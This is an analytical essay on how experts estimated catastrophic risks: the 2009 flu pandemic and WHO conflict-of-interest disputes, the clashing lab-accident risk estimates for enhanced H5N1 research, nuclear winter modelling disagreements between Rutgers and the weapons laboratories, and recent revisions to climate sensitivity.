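Nabarro had also said in 2005 that he was almost certain there would be another pandemic soon. One began in 2009, but it was caused by an H1N1 virus from pigs and was much milder than the forecasts for H5N1. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Researchers later estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people had died in the first year, less than 0.01% of the world's population.

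The WHO had declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009, which activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance. Critics in the Council of Europe accused drug companies of influencing the decision. In 2010 an investigation in the *British Medical Journal* found that some scientists who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines, and that the WHO had not disclosed this. Shortly before the declaration, the WHO had also removed a statement from its website that pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths.

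Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme, chaired a review for the WHO. In 2011 the review criticised the WHO's handling of conflicts of interest and its confusing definitions, but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced its decisions. The WHO had appointed the reviewers, so critics had some reason to doubt their independence. But the formal test for declaring a pandemic was sustained spread in more than one region, and the virus had clearly met it. There is good evidence of undisclosed payments, but little evidence that they affected the declaration. The dispute was also partly about the word "pandemic", which many people took to imply a severe disease, although the WHO's test did not measure severity.

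### How two estimates of laboratory risk came to differ by a factor of 40 million

In the early 2010s scientists altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which meant that an accident might start a pandemic. The American government paused funding for such work in 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and gave an illustrative estimate of the risk. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies in Rotterdam, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015).

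Both sides multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Both started with the same American records, which showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated a risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. Fouchier estimated the risk for his own laboratory at far less than once in 33 billion years. The table converts his figures, which were per worker, to a laboratory with ten workers, and uses the upper end of each side's range.

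| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 1 in a million | 2,000 |
| Infection spreads widely | 60% | 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | About 0.1% | 3 in 100 billion | 40 million |

The larger disagreement is about what happens after an infection. Fouchier divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated worker on antiviral drugs would release less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. Quarantine and prompt treatment work only if somebody notices the exposure. The assumption that somebody would notice accounts for most of the two factors of 100, and therefore for more of the gap than any other assumption.

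It is also a weak assumption. In their reply to Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that people had failed to notice a number of past laboratory infections before they spread. Even for a detected infection, they thought that drugs and vaccination would cut transmission by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, an outside review of the dispute, cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of laboratory escapes would go undetected. If 5% do, and 60% of those spread, the chance of spread is at least

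0.05 × 0.6 = 3%

which is a thousand times Fouchier's figure. With his own infection rate left unchanged, the estimate then becomes one pandemic in about 33 million years instead of 33 billion.

The infection rate has problems too. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier took the rate for viruses to be below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. But when a record of N years contains no events, the usual 95% upper limit on the annual rate is about 3/N, which here is 0.15%, close to the 0.2% he was disputing. The record also covered only American laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) lists three laboratory-associated SARS outbreaks in Asia in 2003 and 2004. Fouchier then lowered the rate further to account for vaccination and treatment, but Lipsitch and Inglesby note that many workers in the original records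 already had such protection.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has a different weakness, because it applies an average for many kinds of laboratory to a few with unusually strict precautions. They accepted that these precautions should lower the risk, but said nobody had measured by how much. Both sides also had a position to defend, since Fouchier wanted to resume his experiments and his critics wanted them to remain on hold. When Lipsitch presented his figures at a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense", according to Rozell.

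A later, much more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance that an accident in this kind of research would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year for the whole United States, as *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports. If ten laboratories shared that risk equally, the low end of the range for each would be more than 60,000 times Fouchier's estimate, and the high end would only just reach the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Their estimate may therefore have been too high, but by far less than Fouchier's was too low.

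### Curves fitted to a handful of pandemics

Insurers estimated the risk of natural pandemics with the method they use for hurricanes and floods. Their modellers simulate many outbreaks, varying where each starts and how far it spreads, and plot how often the death toll passes each level, which gives an exceedance curve. One such exercise put the annual probability of an influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%, or 39% to 63% over a century if the risk is constant.

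Fan and colleagues used this result to estimate the average yearly loss from influenza pandemics. They measured severity, s, in deaths per 10,000 people and described the annual probability of exceeding it as

r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−(1 + 1/(1 − f))

where m sets the scale and f the fatness of the tail. They estimated f at −2, which makes the exponent −4/3. At the severe end of the curve, a pandemic ten times as deadly is then about 21 times as rare.

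The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per year, which they estimate at about 720,000. Severe pandemics contribute 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people to this average and moderate ones 0.05, so about 95% of the expected deaths come from pandemics like the one in 1918. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the part of the curve with the least data.

Only one influenza pandemic in roughly 300 years of records was that severe. A simple count gives an annual probability of 0.33%, but because it is based on a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.008% to 1.9%. The insurers' range of 0.5% to 1% falls inside that interval, but so would many other estimates. Fan and colleagues fitted the severe end of their curve to the output of earlier models, so its agreement with those models is not independent confirmation. They called their estimates relatively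 crude, partly because pandemics are rare.

### The implied chance of an event the size of COVID-19

None of these studies gave a figure for a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, but their numbers set rough limits on what that figure would be. The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.19% of the world's population. That is more than twice the toll of the worst of the six milder pandemics and about a sixth of the lowest estimate for 1918.

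The chance of a pandemic at least that severe must be higher than the chance of another 1918, which was 0.5% to 1% a year, and lower than the chance of any pandemic as large as the seven in the record, which was 2.3% a year (seven in 300 years). The estimates available in 2019 therefore implied an annual probability between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 43, or a 5% to 21% chance in the following decade.

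Those limits are for influenza alone. Fan and colleagues cited modelling in which influenza was likely to cause most pandemic deaths, and concluded that preparation should concentrate on it. A coronavirus caused COVID-19, and another had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2003. Adding the risk from other viruses would have raised the estimate, but nobody could have calculated by how much from the influenza record.

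## Nuclear winter since 2006, renewed predictions and a split between institutions

While few scientists were studying nuclear winter, the world's nuclear arsenal shrank by about two-thirds and more countries acquired weapons. In 2006 Brian Toon and Richard Turco, two members of the TTAPS group that had predicted nuclear winter in 1983, returned to the subject with Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. They concluded that a war between two smaller nuclear powers could change the global climate. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that this was highly unlikely.

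### A war with 100 small bombs

In the group's scenario, India and Pakistan each drop 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, on the other's most crowded cities. *Consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon 2007) found the effects "unexpectedly large" for bombs of that size. The 100 bombs have only 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's nuclear arsenal, but the smoke comes from the burning cities. The group estimated that 1 to 5 Tg of soot would reach the upper troposphere, the top of the layer of air in which weather forms.

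*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) put 5 Tg, the top of that range, into a NASA climate model. The global average temperature was 1.25 °C lower for several years and still 0.5 °C lower after a decade. Rain and snow decreased by about 10%. This is far milder than the nuclear winter predicted in 1983, but it would make the Northern Hemisphere colder than during the Little Ice Age, the cold centuries before industrialisation.

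The cooling lasted so long because of where the soot went. As in Robert Malone's earlier simulations, sunlight heated the soot and made it rise, a process called self-lofting. But the models of the 1980s had no air above 38 km, and several stopped far lower, so they limited how high the smoke could go. The new model reached 80 km, and in it the soot rose almost to the top of the stratosphere. The share of soot left after t years is roughly

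e^(−t/L)

where L is its average lifetime. In the model L was 6 years, compared with 1 year for the particles from a large volcanic eruption and about a week for particles in the lower atmosphere. A tonne of soot in the stratosphere therefore blocks sunlight for about 300 times as long as a tonne that stays in the weather below.

### The 150 Tg case

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, used the same model to simulate much larger wars. They were responding partly to a belief among policymakers that the "nuclear autumn" debate of 1986 had disproved the theory. They assumed that using the world's whole arsenal would produce roughly 150 Tg of smoke, and that using a third of it would produce 50 Tg.

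In the 150 Tg simulation, the planet cooled by 7 to 8 °C for several years and was still 4 °C colder after a decade. For comparison, the planet was about 5 °C colder than today at the coldest point of the last ice age. Nights in Ukraine stayed below freezing for more than two years. In the 50 Tg simulation, the cooling was about half as large but lasted just as long.

Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case in 2019 with a more detailed model that let soot particles grow. The soot fell out sooner, but the cooling in the first few years was slightly greater. *Rutgers Study*, a university press release (Bates 2019), presented this as confirmation of the earlier result. Both teams assumed the 150 Tg, so the new study confirms only how the climate would respond to that much soot at that height.

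A Soviet simulation used about 150 Tg of smoke in 1983, for a war with a third of the weapons then in existence. The 2007 team chose its amounts to match earlier studies, so that readers could compare the results. The world had more than 20,000 warheads in 2007 and has about 12,000 now, but 150 Tg is still the standard large case. Keeping it makes sense for comparing models, but it has become more extreme as a forecast, unless each warhead would now produce more smoke. That is possible, because cities have grown.

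### Estimates of famine and ozone loss

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) fed the climate results into models of crops, livestock and fisheries. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) estimate about 6 billion deaths for the 150 Tg case and say that famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people after smaller wars.

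These figures depend on assumptions about behaviour. The researchers assume that all international food trade stops, and that people waste nothing and finish their stored food within months. In their scenario, people eat half the livestock in the first year, and then much of the grain that would have fed the remaining animals. They also assume each country gives full rations to as many people as it can, and count everyone else as starving. They did not model farmers switching to hardier crops, which would lower the toll, or fallout, wrecked transport and fertiliser shortages, which would raise it.

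The assumption about trade matters most for the smaller wars. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues found that 5 Tg of soot would cut the world's harvest of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. Mass starvation from a loss of that size would depend largely on whether countries kept selling food to one another.

Estimates of ozone loss have risen again, after falling in the 1970s and early 1980s. In 2014, modellers expected the 5 Tg war to cause a loss of 20 to 25%. In 2025, after adding chlorine and bromine from burning cities, they expected about 40%. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, calculate that this loss could cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. For the 150 Tg war, they expect slightly fewer skin cancer deaths than without a war, because the smoke would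 block so much ultraviolet light at first. Both changes are tiny compared with the estimated deaths from famine.

### Why Los Alamos got a different answer

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos re-examined the India-Pakistan scenario in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireball, the fire and the rising plume instead of assuming how high the smoke would go. When they started their climate model with 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, they got much the same cooling as Robock's group. But their simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain soon removes it. With that soot, the effect on global temperature was much smaller and became indistinguishable from normal variation within five years.

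So the two groups agreed on how soot high in the atmosphere affects the climate, and gave similar estimates of how much soot the fires would produce. They disagreed about how high the soot would rise, which depends on the heat of the fire and therefore on the fuel load, the mass of burnable material per unit of area. With enough fuel and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in the surrounding air and drives a strong column of smoke upwards. A fire with less fuel tends to move along a front with the wind, and its smoke stays lower.

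Los Alamos had based its target on a suburban part of Atlanta. In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that such a place has too little fuel for a firestorm and is a poor stand-in for the centre of a South Asian city. The Los Alamos team replied with new simulations that included a far higher fuel load. A firestorm formed, but the team still found that very little soot reached the stratosphere.

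That result has its own weaknesses. The fires at Hiroshima burned for hours, but the fire simulation covered only 40 minutes, because even that took 5,000 processors about four days. It also treated the air as dry, but in a real plume water vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. When other researchers varied the weather in a fire model, moisture affected the height of the smoke more than anything else they tested.

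Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, the other main weapons design laboratory, published a third study in 2020. Like Robock's group, they assumed that all 100 bombs would start large fires, releasing 5 Tg of soot in total. They then simulated how high the smoke would rise for different fuel loads.

| Study of the 100-bomb war | Soot | Height of the smoke | Effect on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
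| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 5 Tg, assumed | Starts in the upper troposphere, by assumption | 1.25 °C of cooling, still 0.5 °C after ten years |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | 3.7 Tg, simulated | Almost all below 12 km | Much smaller, gone within five years |
| Wagman and colleagues, 2020, dense fuel | 5 Tg, assumed | Reaches the upper troposphere, then rises further | Cooling for about four years |
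| Wagman and colleagues, 2020, sparse fuel | 5 Tg, assumed | Stays low | Little |

The Livermore results suggest that both other groups could be right, but about different cities. Nautilus Institute's *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan* also traces the dispute to fuel loads, the type of fire and where each group put the soot, and adds that neither group had considered some of the physics that might matter.

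Los Alamos was right that scientists need to calculate how high the smoke rises, but a suburb is the wrong place to calculate it for, as Robock's group argued. The 5 Tg case is closer to a worst case than a best estimate. It is the top of the group's own range and requires nearly every target to burn fiercely, while of the two cities attacked with nuclear weapons, only Hiroshima had a firestorm.

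Outsiders cannot easily check the Los Alamos result because the laboratory's data and code are hard to obtain, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. The review adds that most of the other studies come from a small number of researchers and rely on the same underlying model data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

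### Smoke from wildfires

In August 2017, smoke from wildfires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere and kept rising. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, described this as the first observation of the self-lofting that scientists had predicted in the 1980s. Toon and Robock co-wrote the study of the smoke. According to Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, the team's climate model closely matched the observations when the modelled smoke contained a certain amount of black carbon, the dark part of soot. The team also found that ozone breaks down smoke in the stratosphere, so models need to include this process to predict how long the smoke lasts. The Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 put between 0.4 and 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere. Some of it climbed to 35 km, and instruments could still detect it 15 months later.

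These fires show that sunlight can lift smoke that is already high, so they support the part of the theory that made the 2007 estimates more severe. They can't show whether smoke from a burning city would rise high enough for this to begin. Forests and cities contain different fuels, and smoke from large fires often doesn't reach the stratosphere. NASA's *SAGE III and INSPYRE Assess PyroCb‑Driven Stratospheric Smoke Injection from 2026 Wildfires* (2026) reports that smoke from Canada's fires in the summer of 2026 travelled thousands of miles without leaving the troposphere. NASA says that how fires inject smoke into the stratosphere is "not fully understood" and has planned flights to study it.

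Direct samples of wildfire smoke have also raised doubts about the particle size used in simulations. In *Enhanced radiative cooling by large aerosol particles from wildfire-driven thunderstorms*, Li, Dykema and colleagues (2025) analysed high-altitude smoke from a New Mexico fire five days after it began. The particles were about 500 nanometres wide, roughly twice the usual width at lower altitudes, according to the Space.com article *Wildfire smoke lofted miles high could have an unexpected effect*. The 2007 simulations used soot particles about 200 nanometres wide and kept them that size. Larger particles fall faster, so if soot from cities clumps in the same way, the cooling might end sooner than those simulations predicted.

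### A new estimate from Hiroshima

The firestorm at Hiroshima, the only nuclear one on record, is more directly relevant than any wildfire, but nobody measured the height of its smoke at the time. A group at Hiroshima City University used a photograph to estimate that the cloud reached about 16 km, twice the figure the city had been using (Tokai 2010, *Research by Hiroshima City University reveals mushroom cloud reached height*).

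In 2026 David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published a different calculation in *Geophysical Research Letters*. Starr (2026) explains the method in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*. The navigator of the *Enola Gay*, which bombed Hiroshima, wrote "CLOUD GONE" in his log 97 minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 757 km away and 7.4 km up. According to a military memorandum, haze rather than the curve of the Earth had limited the crew's view, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon.

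The geometry is simple if light travels in straight lines. From a height h, the horizon is at a distance of about

√(2Rh)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. From the plane, the horizon was about 308 km away. The cloud was another 449 km beyond it, so its top had to be about 16 km high to be visible. But air bends light downwards, which lets people see farther round the curve of the Earth. Romps and colleagues reconstructed the weather that day, ran 100,000 simulations and concluded with 95% confidence that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 km.

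This supports Robock's group, whose simulations started with soot in a layer between roughly 9 and 13 km. But it doesn't show how much soot was at that height. The calculation also depends on the navigator having written his note as soon as he lost sight of the cloud. If he wrote it ten minutes late, the plane would have been nearly 80 km closer to the cloud when he lost sight of it, and the minimum height would fall by about a third.

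### The National Academies report of 2025

The US National Academies review published in June 2025 did not settle the dispute. Its committee used classified information to examine how scientists model the fires, but it did no modelling of its own and did not link any of its four war scenarios to an outcome. The largest scenario is a 2,000-warhead exchange between major powers, and another is a 150-warhead war between regional powers.

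Some earlier studies had assumed that countries would use all their weapons. The committee thought about half was more likely, because a country would keep some in reserve against other enemies. That reasoning goes back to studies from 1975 and 1985. If smoke is proportional to the number of weapons used, using half the weapons in the 150 Tg war would produce 75 Tg. This is between the two large cases that Robock's group simulated in 2007, so the cooling would be somewhere between about 4 and 8 °C. Using half the weapons would make the war less severe, but it would not remove the danger if the smoke rose as Robock's group expects.

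The committee had much more confidence in climate models than in models of burning cities. It found that researchers know too little about what modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how much soot the fires emit and how much of that soot rain removes. It warned that past city fires may be a poor guide, because buildings and their contents have changed. That caution applies to Hiroshima, which was largely wooden in 1945.

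The National Academies committee recommended a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run their own models from the same inputs. Climate scientists have long used such projects to find out why their models disagree. If Los Alamos, Livermore and Rutgers all simulated the same city in the same weather, they could see how much of their disagreement came from the choice of target and how much from the fire models.

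### Whether conclusions follow affiliation

The historian Andrew Ross argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that the split has more to do with institutions than with physics. He writes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. The weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps open the option of striking first. That option looks much worse if the smoke from a successful attack would starve the attacker's own population.

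The pattern Ross describes is real, but Livermore is a large exception. Robock, Xia and Mian list its 2020 study among several that found results similar to their own, and Livermore scientists had also predicted strong cooling in the 1980s. The recent contrast is therefore mainly between Los Alamos and the Rutgers group, and two groups are too few to show that affiliation determines results.

Robock's side has commitments too. Its 2007 paper on large wars calls in its abstract for further cuts in nuclear arsenals. The 2026 article asks Congress to make the Pentagon include climate effects in its planning, and criticizes key federal agencies for not funding such research. Private donors have supported it, including Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. Rutgers University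 lists a 2024 presentation by Toon under the name "Future of Life Project". Ross was writing for the magazine of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group.

Institutional interests could most easily have influenced the research where there was little evidence to guide a choice. Robock's group chose the top of its range for soot and assumed a starting height for it, and Los Alamos chose to model a fire in a suburb. Each choice favoured the conclusion that suited the institution making it. But each also has an innocent explanation, since Robock's group wanted to know what smoke high in the atmosphere would do and Los Alamos wanted to test a detailed fire model on a place it could map. Ross accepts that criticism of the civilian scientists is often legitimate. His more practical complaint is that the weapons laboratories have far greater resources and do not work with the civilian scientists.

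### The missing probability

None of these studies gives a numerical probability of nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues came closest when they called significant global cooling after a limited exchange "highly unlikely", and that is a judgement about what would happen if the war took place. To estimate the risk itself, an analyst would need

P(nuclear winter) = P(war) × P(enough soot stays high, given war)

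The dispute over fires concerns only the second factor, but it could change the estimated risk a great deal. If the annual probability of a war were 1%, for instance, a 50% chance that the war put enough soot high in the atmosphere would give a yearly risk of 1 in 200, and a 5% chance would give 1 in 2,000.

The next major assessment will come from an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the UN General Assembly voted to set up in December 2024. It will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour and that the United States abstained. The panel was still at work in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), and should report in 2027.

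## Climate sensitivity since 2013, a narrower range and a new dispute over its upper end

Unlike nuclear winter researchers, climate scientists publish probabilities for their main figure, climate sensitivity. Its likely range hardly changed for more than thirty years, until the IPCC halved it in 2021, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Most of the narrowing came from ruling out low values. Researchers still disagree about the high values, which matter more for catastrophic risk.

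### Three kinds of evidence in one calculation

The IPCC's new range followed *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020). The 25 scientists who wrote it included James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, who had earlier criticised the flat priors behind many high estimates.

The team used three kinds of evidence. The first was what physics, satellites and detailed cloud models show about individual feedbacks. The second was the warming since the nineteenth century. The third was past climates, mainly the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the planet was 3 to 7 °C colder, and a warm period in the Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, when it was 1 to 5 °C warmer.

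For each possible sensitivity, the team calculated how well it fitted each of the three kinds of evidence, then multiplied the results together. Suppose a sensitivity of 1.5 °C fits each kind only a fifth as well as 3 °C does. No single kind of evidence rules out 1.5 °C, but if the errors in the three kinds are independent, it fits all three together only 1/125 as well as 3 °C does.

Sherwood and colleagues estimated a median effective sensitivity of 3.1 °C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. Scientists extrapolate effective sensitivity from the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. The 66% range for equilibrium sensitivity was almost the same, at 2.6 to 4.1 °C.

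Warming since the nineteenth century was the strongest evidence against low values, and the last ice age was the strongest evidence against high ones. A sensitivity above 4.5 °C would require clouds to amplify warming more than satellites and cloud models suggest, and something, such as particles from burning fuel, to have hidden much of the warming so far. It would probably also require ice sheets and dust to have cooled the ice-age planet much less than expected.

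Combining different kinds of evidence by multiplication gives too narrow a range if one mistake affects two of them in the same direction. The team found one important possible source of such a mistake, the geographical pattern of ocean warming, which affects the evidence from both process understanding and the recent record. Allowing for it only slightly widened the 90% range based on those two kinds of evidence, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C.

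The choice of prior mattered more. The main calculation used a flat prior on feedbacks. Switching to a flat prior on sensitivity, with all the evidence still included, raised the top of the 90% range from 4.7 to 5.7 °C and more than doubled the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, from 7% to about 18%.

### How much of the change came from new evidence

Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, attribute the narrower range partly to new evidence and partly to the new approach. The 2020 assessment put more weight on the approach, attributing the narrower range mainly to scientists' willingness to combine evidence in a way they had not been ready to before.

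The IPCC could not easily have done this itself, because it reviews published research and is not allowed to conduct its own. So when the kinds of evidence disagreed in 2013, it returned to the old range.

One of the team's tests shows roughly how much of the narrowing came from the method and how much from new evidence. It leaves out process understanding, which had improved a great deal and which earlier assessments had not used as a separate line of evidence. Without it, the 66% range is 2.4 to 4.1 °C. That is 1.7 °C wide, compared with 1.3 °C for the full calculation and 3 °C for the IPCC's 2013 range. Most of the narrowing therefore remains without the newest kind of evidence, which suggests that much of it came from the method. The test can't separate the two exactly, because the other evidence had improved as well. The result also depends on the prior, since a flat prior on sensitivity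 gives 2.8 to 5.2 °C when process understanding is left out.

Sherwood and colleagues write that the stronger result came "almost entirely from bringing up the low end". Across all the alternative assumptions they considered plausible, the 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5 °C. The Charney committee chose the same upper limit in 1979.

### The IPCC's treatment of hot models

In 2021 the IPCC adopted a slightly wider range than the 2020 assessment. Its very likely range was 2 to 5 °C, and its best estimate, the first it had given since 2007, was 3 °C. In 2013 it had put the chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C at up to 10%. In 2021 it put the chance of any value outside 2 to 5 °C at no more than 10%, so the upper tail of its estimate also became shorter.

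Meanwhile, the range of sensitivities across climate models widened, from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation to 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the new one. If the IPCC had treated the spread of the models as the range of uncertainty, it would have had to widen its estimate.

Instead, it separated its projections from the models' own sensitivities. It adjusted the models' global temperature results using observed warming and its own assessment of sensitivity. It also described many effects at fixed levels of warming, such as 2 °C, rather than at fixed dates. A model that warms too fast can still show how rainfall might change in a world 2 °C warmer.

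The IPCC set aside the hottest models in 2021 mainly because independent evidence gave it reason to distrust them. This differs from 1990, when it kept its established range even though some models fell outside it. The 2020 assessment had not used the models' overall sensitivities as evidence, and both the highest and lowest values fitted its evidence poorly. Sherwood and Forest also describe a very sensitive model that produced much larger changes in past climates than the geological evidence allows, while an improved model with a sensitivity of 4 °C did well.

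### Why the location of warming matters

How much extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming depends on where the surface warms, because clouds respond differently in different places. Scientists call this the pattern effect. The simplest calculations leave it out and assume that the amount is always the same.

Low clouds over cool oceans reflect a lot of sunlight. When the warmest tropical waters heat up, they warm the air high above much of the planet. This traps moist air near the surface over cooler seas and helps low clouds form there. If the cooler seas warm more than the tropical waters, the low clouds thin, more sunlight reaches the water and the warming increases.

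From 1980 to 2005 the eastern Pacific warmed little or even cooled, and low cloud there increased. Climate models had generally predicted more warming in the east. The increased cloud slowed global warming during those years, so the climate may prove more sensitive than it appeared from the temperature record if the eastern Pacific catches up.

The size of the effect can be seen from the relation

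sensitivity = 4 / heat loss per degree

where 4 watts per square metre is the heat trapped by doubled carbon dioxide. Suppose that past warming implies a heat loss of 1.5 watts per square metre per degree. The sensitivity is then 2.7 °C. Sherwood and colleagues estimated that the recent pattern had increased the heat loss by about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.3. Removing that increase leaves a heat loss of 1.0 and raises the sensitivity to 4 °C.

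### A lower estimate from the Pliocene and the last ice age

The correction for past climates goes in the opposite direction. Recent reconstructions estimate that the Pliocene was about 4 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, rather than the 3 °C estimated earlier, and that the last ice age was colder than earlier estimates. Taken at face value, either change suggests a sensitivity of about 4.8 °C.

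In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (January 2026), Cooper, Armour and colleagues accept the new temperatures but not that conclusion. The Pliocene had smaller ice sheets, more vegetation and a different arrangement of land and sea. These differences caused extra warming in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, which reduced low cloud and so warmed the planet further. Carbon dioxide alone would not produce the same pattern today. During the last ice age, huge ice sheets had a similar effect in reverse, adding to the cooling.

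The team ran five atmospheric models with the reconstructed ocean temperatures and with the pattern expected from doubled carbon dioxide. In every model, the planet shed less heat per degree under the Pliocene pattern. The Pliocene evidence gives a heat loss of about 1.0 watt per square metre per degree, for a sensitivity of 4 °C. The correction adds 0.37 to the heat loss, which gives

4 / 1.37 ≈ 2.9 °C

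The full calculation also adjusts for slow feedbacks and lowers the most likely value based on the Pliocene alone from 3.7 to 2.7 °C. After combining this with evidence from the ice age and the other evidence used in 2020, Cooper and colleagues got a median of 2.8 °C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. With a flat prior on sensitivity, the 90% range became 2.3 to 4.6 °C.

The correction is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.32. In the simple calculation, a correction one standard error smaller gives 3.8 °C, and one standard error larger gives 2.4 °C. Much of the uncertainty comes from the Southern Ocean, which has few geological records of temperature. There is good evidence that the pattern effect lowers the estimate, but less evidence that it does so by a full degree.

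### Higher estimates from satellites and clouds

Since the start of the century, satellites have measured the sunlight Earth absorbs and the heat it emits. The planet now absorbs more sunlight and, because it is warmer, emits more heat. The difference between the two, Earth's energy imbalance, has grown.

Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that growth in the imbalance is a weak guide to sensitivity. The separate trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat were more informative, because both were too weak in models with low sensitivity. Every model with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or below fell outside the range of the satellite measurements. The decline in air pollution also lets in more sunlight, but this effect would have to be at least 50% larger than estimated for models with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C to match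 the satellite measurements.

This result conflicts with the estimate from past climates, which puts more than half of the probability below 2.93 °C. It is evidence against low sensitivities, but it does not show that very high ones are likely. The models with sensitivities of 4 °C or more differed widely from one another. A sensitivity can also be correct even if every current model that has it fails, because the models may share faults. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Coupled climate models systematically underestimate the radiation response to surface warming* describes a study that reached the opposite conclusion, that less sensitive models represented the past 22 years more realistically.

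Cloud observations also suggest a higher climate sensitivity. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, used them to estimate the response of high and low clouds to warming. They converted the result into a sensitivity in three ways, and all three raised the estimate. The increase was smallest, and the range widest, in the Bayesian calculation that included other kinds of evidence.

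Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, compared models with the average imbalance from 2001 to 2025 instead of its trend. Models with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C matched it best. The paper describes this range as moderate, although 5 °C is also the top of the IPCC's very likely range. Most models underestimated the trend because their imbalance was too high early in the period and too low later. Bimpiri and colleagues think this pattern fits natural variation or wrongly specified heating better than it fits an underestimated sensitivity. The eastern Pacific also began to warm more after 2005, which may have reduced cloud and increased the trend.

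Two other studies estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for about 70 years. It is lower than equilibrium sensitivity because the oceans are still absorbing heat. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, put it at 1.9 to 2.6 °C. They argue that earlier estimates were too low partly because natural variation had slowed the warming up to 2014. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, included the record heat of 2023 and 2024 and still got 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C.

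| Study | Main evidence | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues | Processes, recent warming, past climates | Effective sensitivity | 3.1 °C (90% range 2.3–4.7) |
| Cooper and colleagues | The same, with corrected past climates | Effective sensitivity | 2.8 °C (90% range 2.1–4.0) |
| Myhre and colleagues | Trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat | Effective sensitivity of models | Models at 2.93 °C or below fail |
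| Bimpiri and colleagues | Average energy imbalance | Effective sensitivity of models | Models at 3–5 °C fit best |
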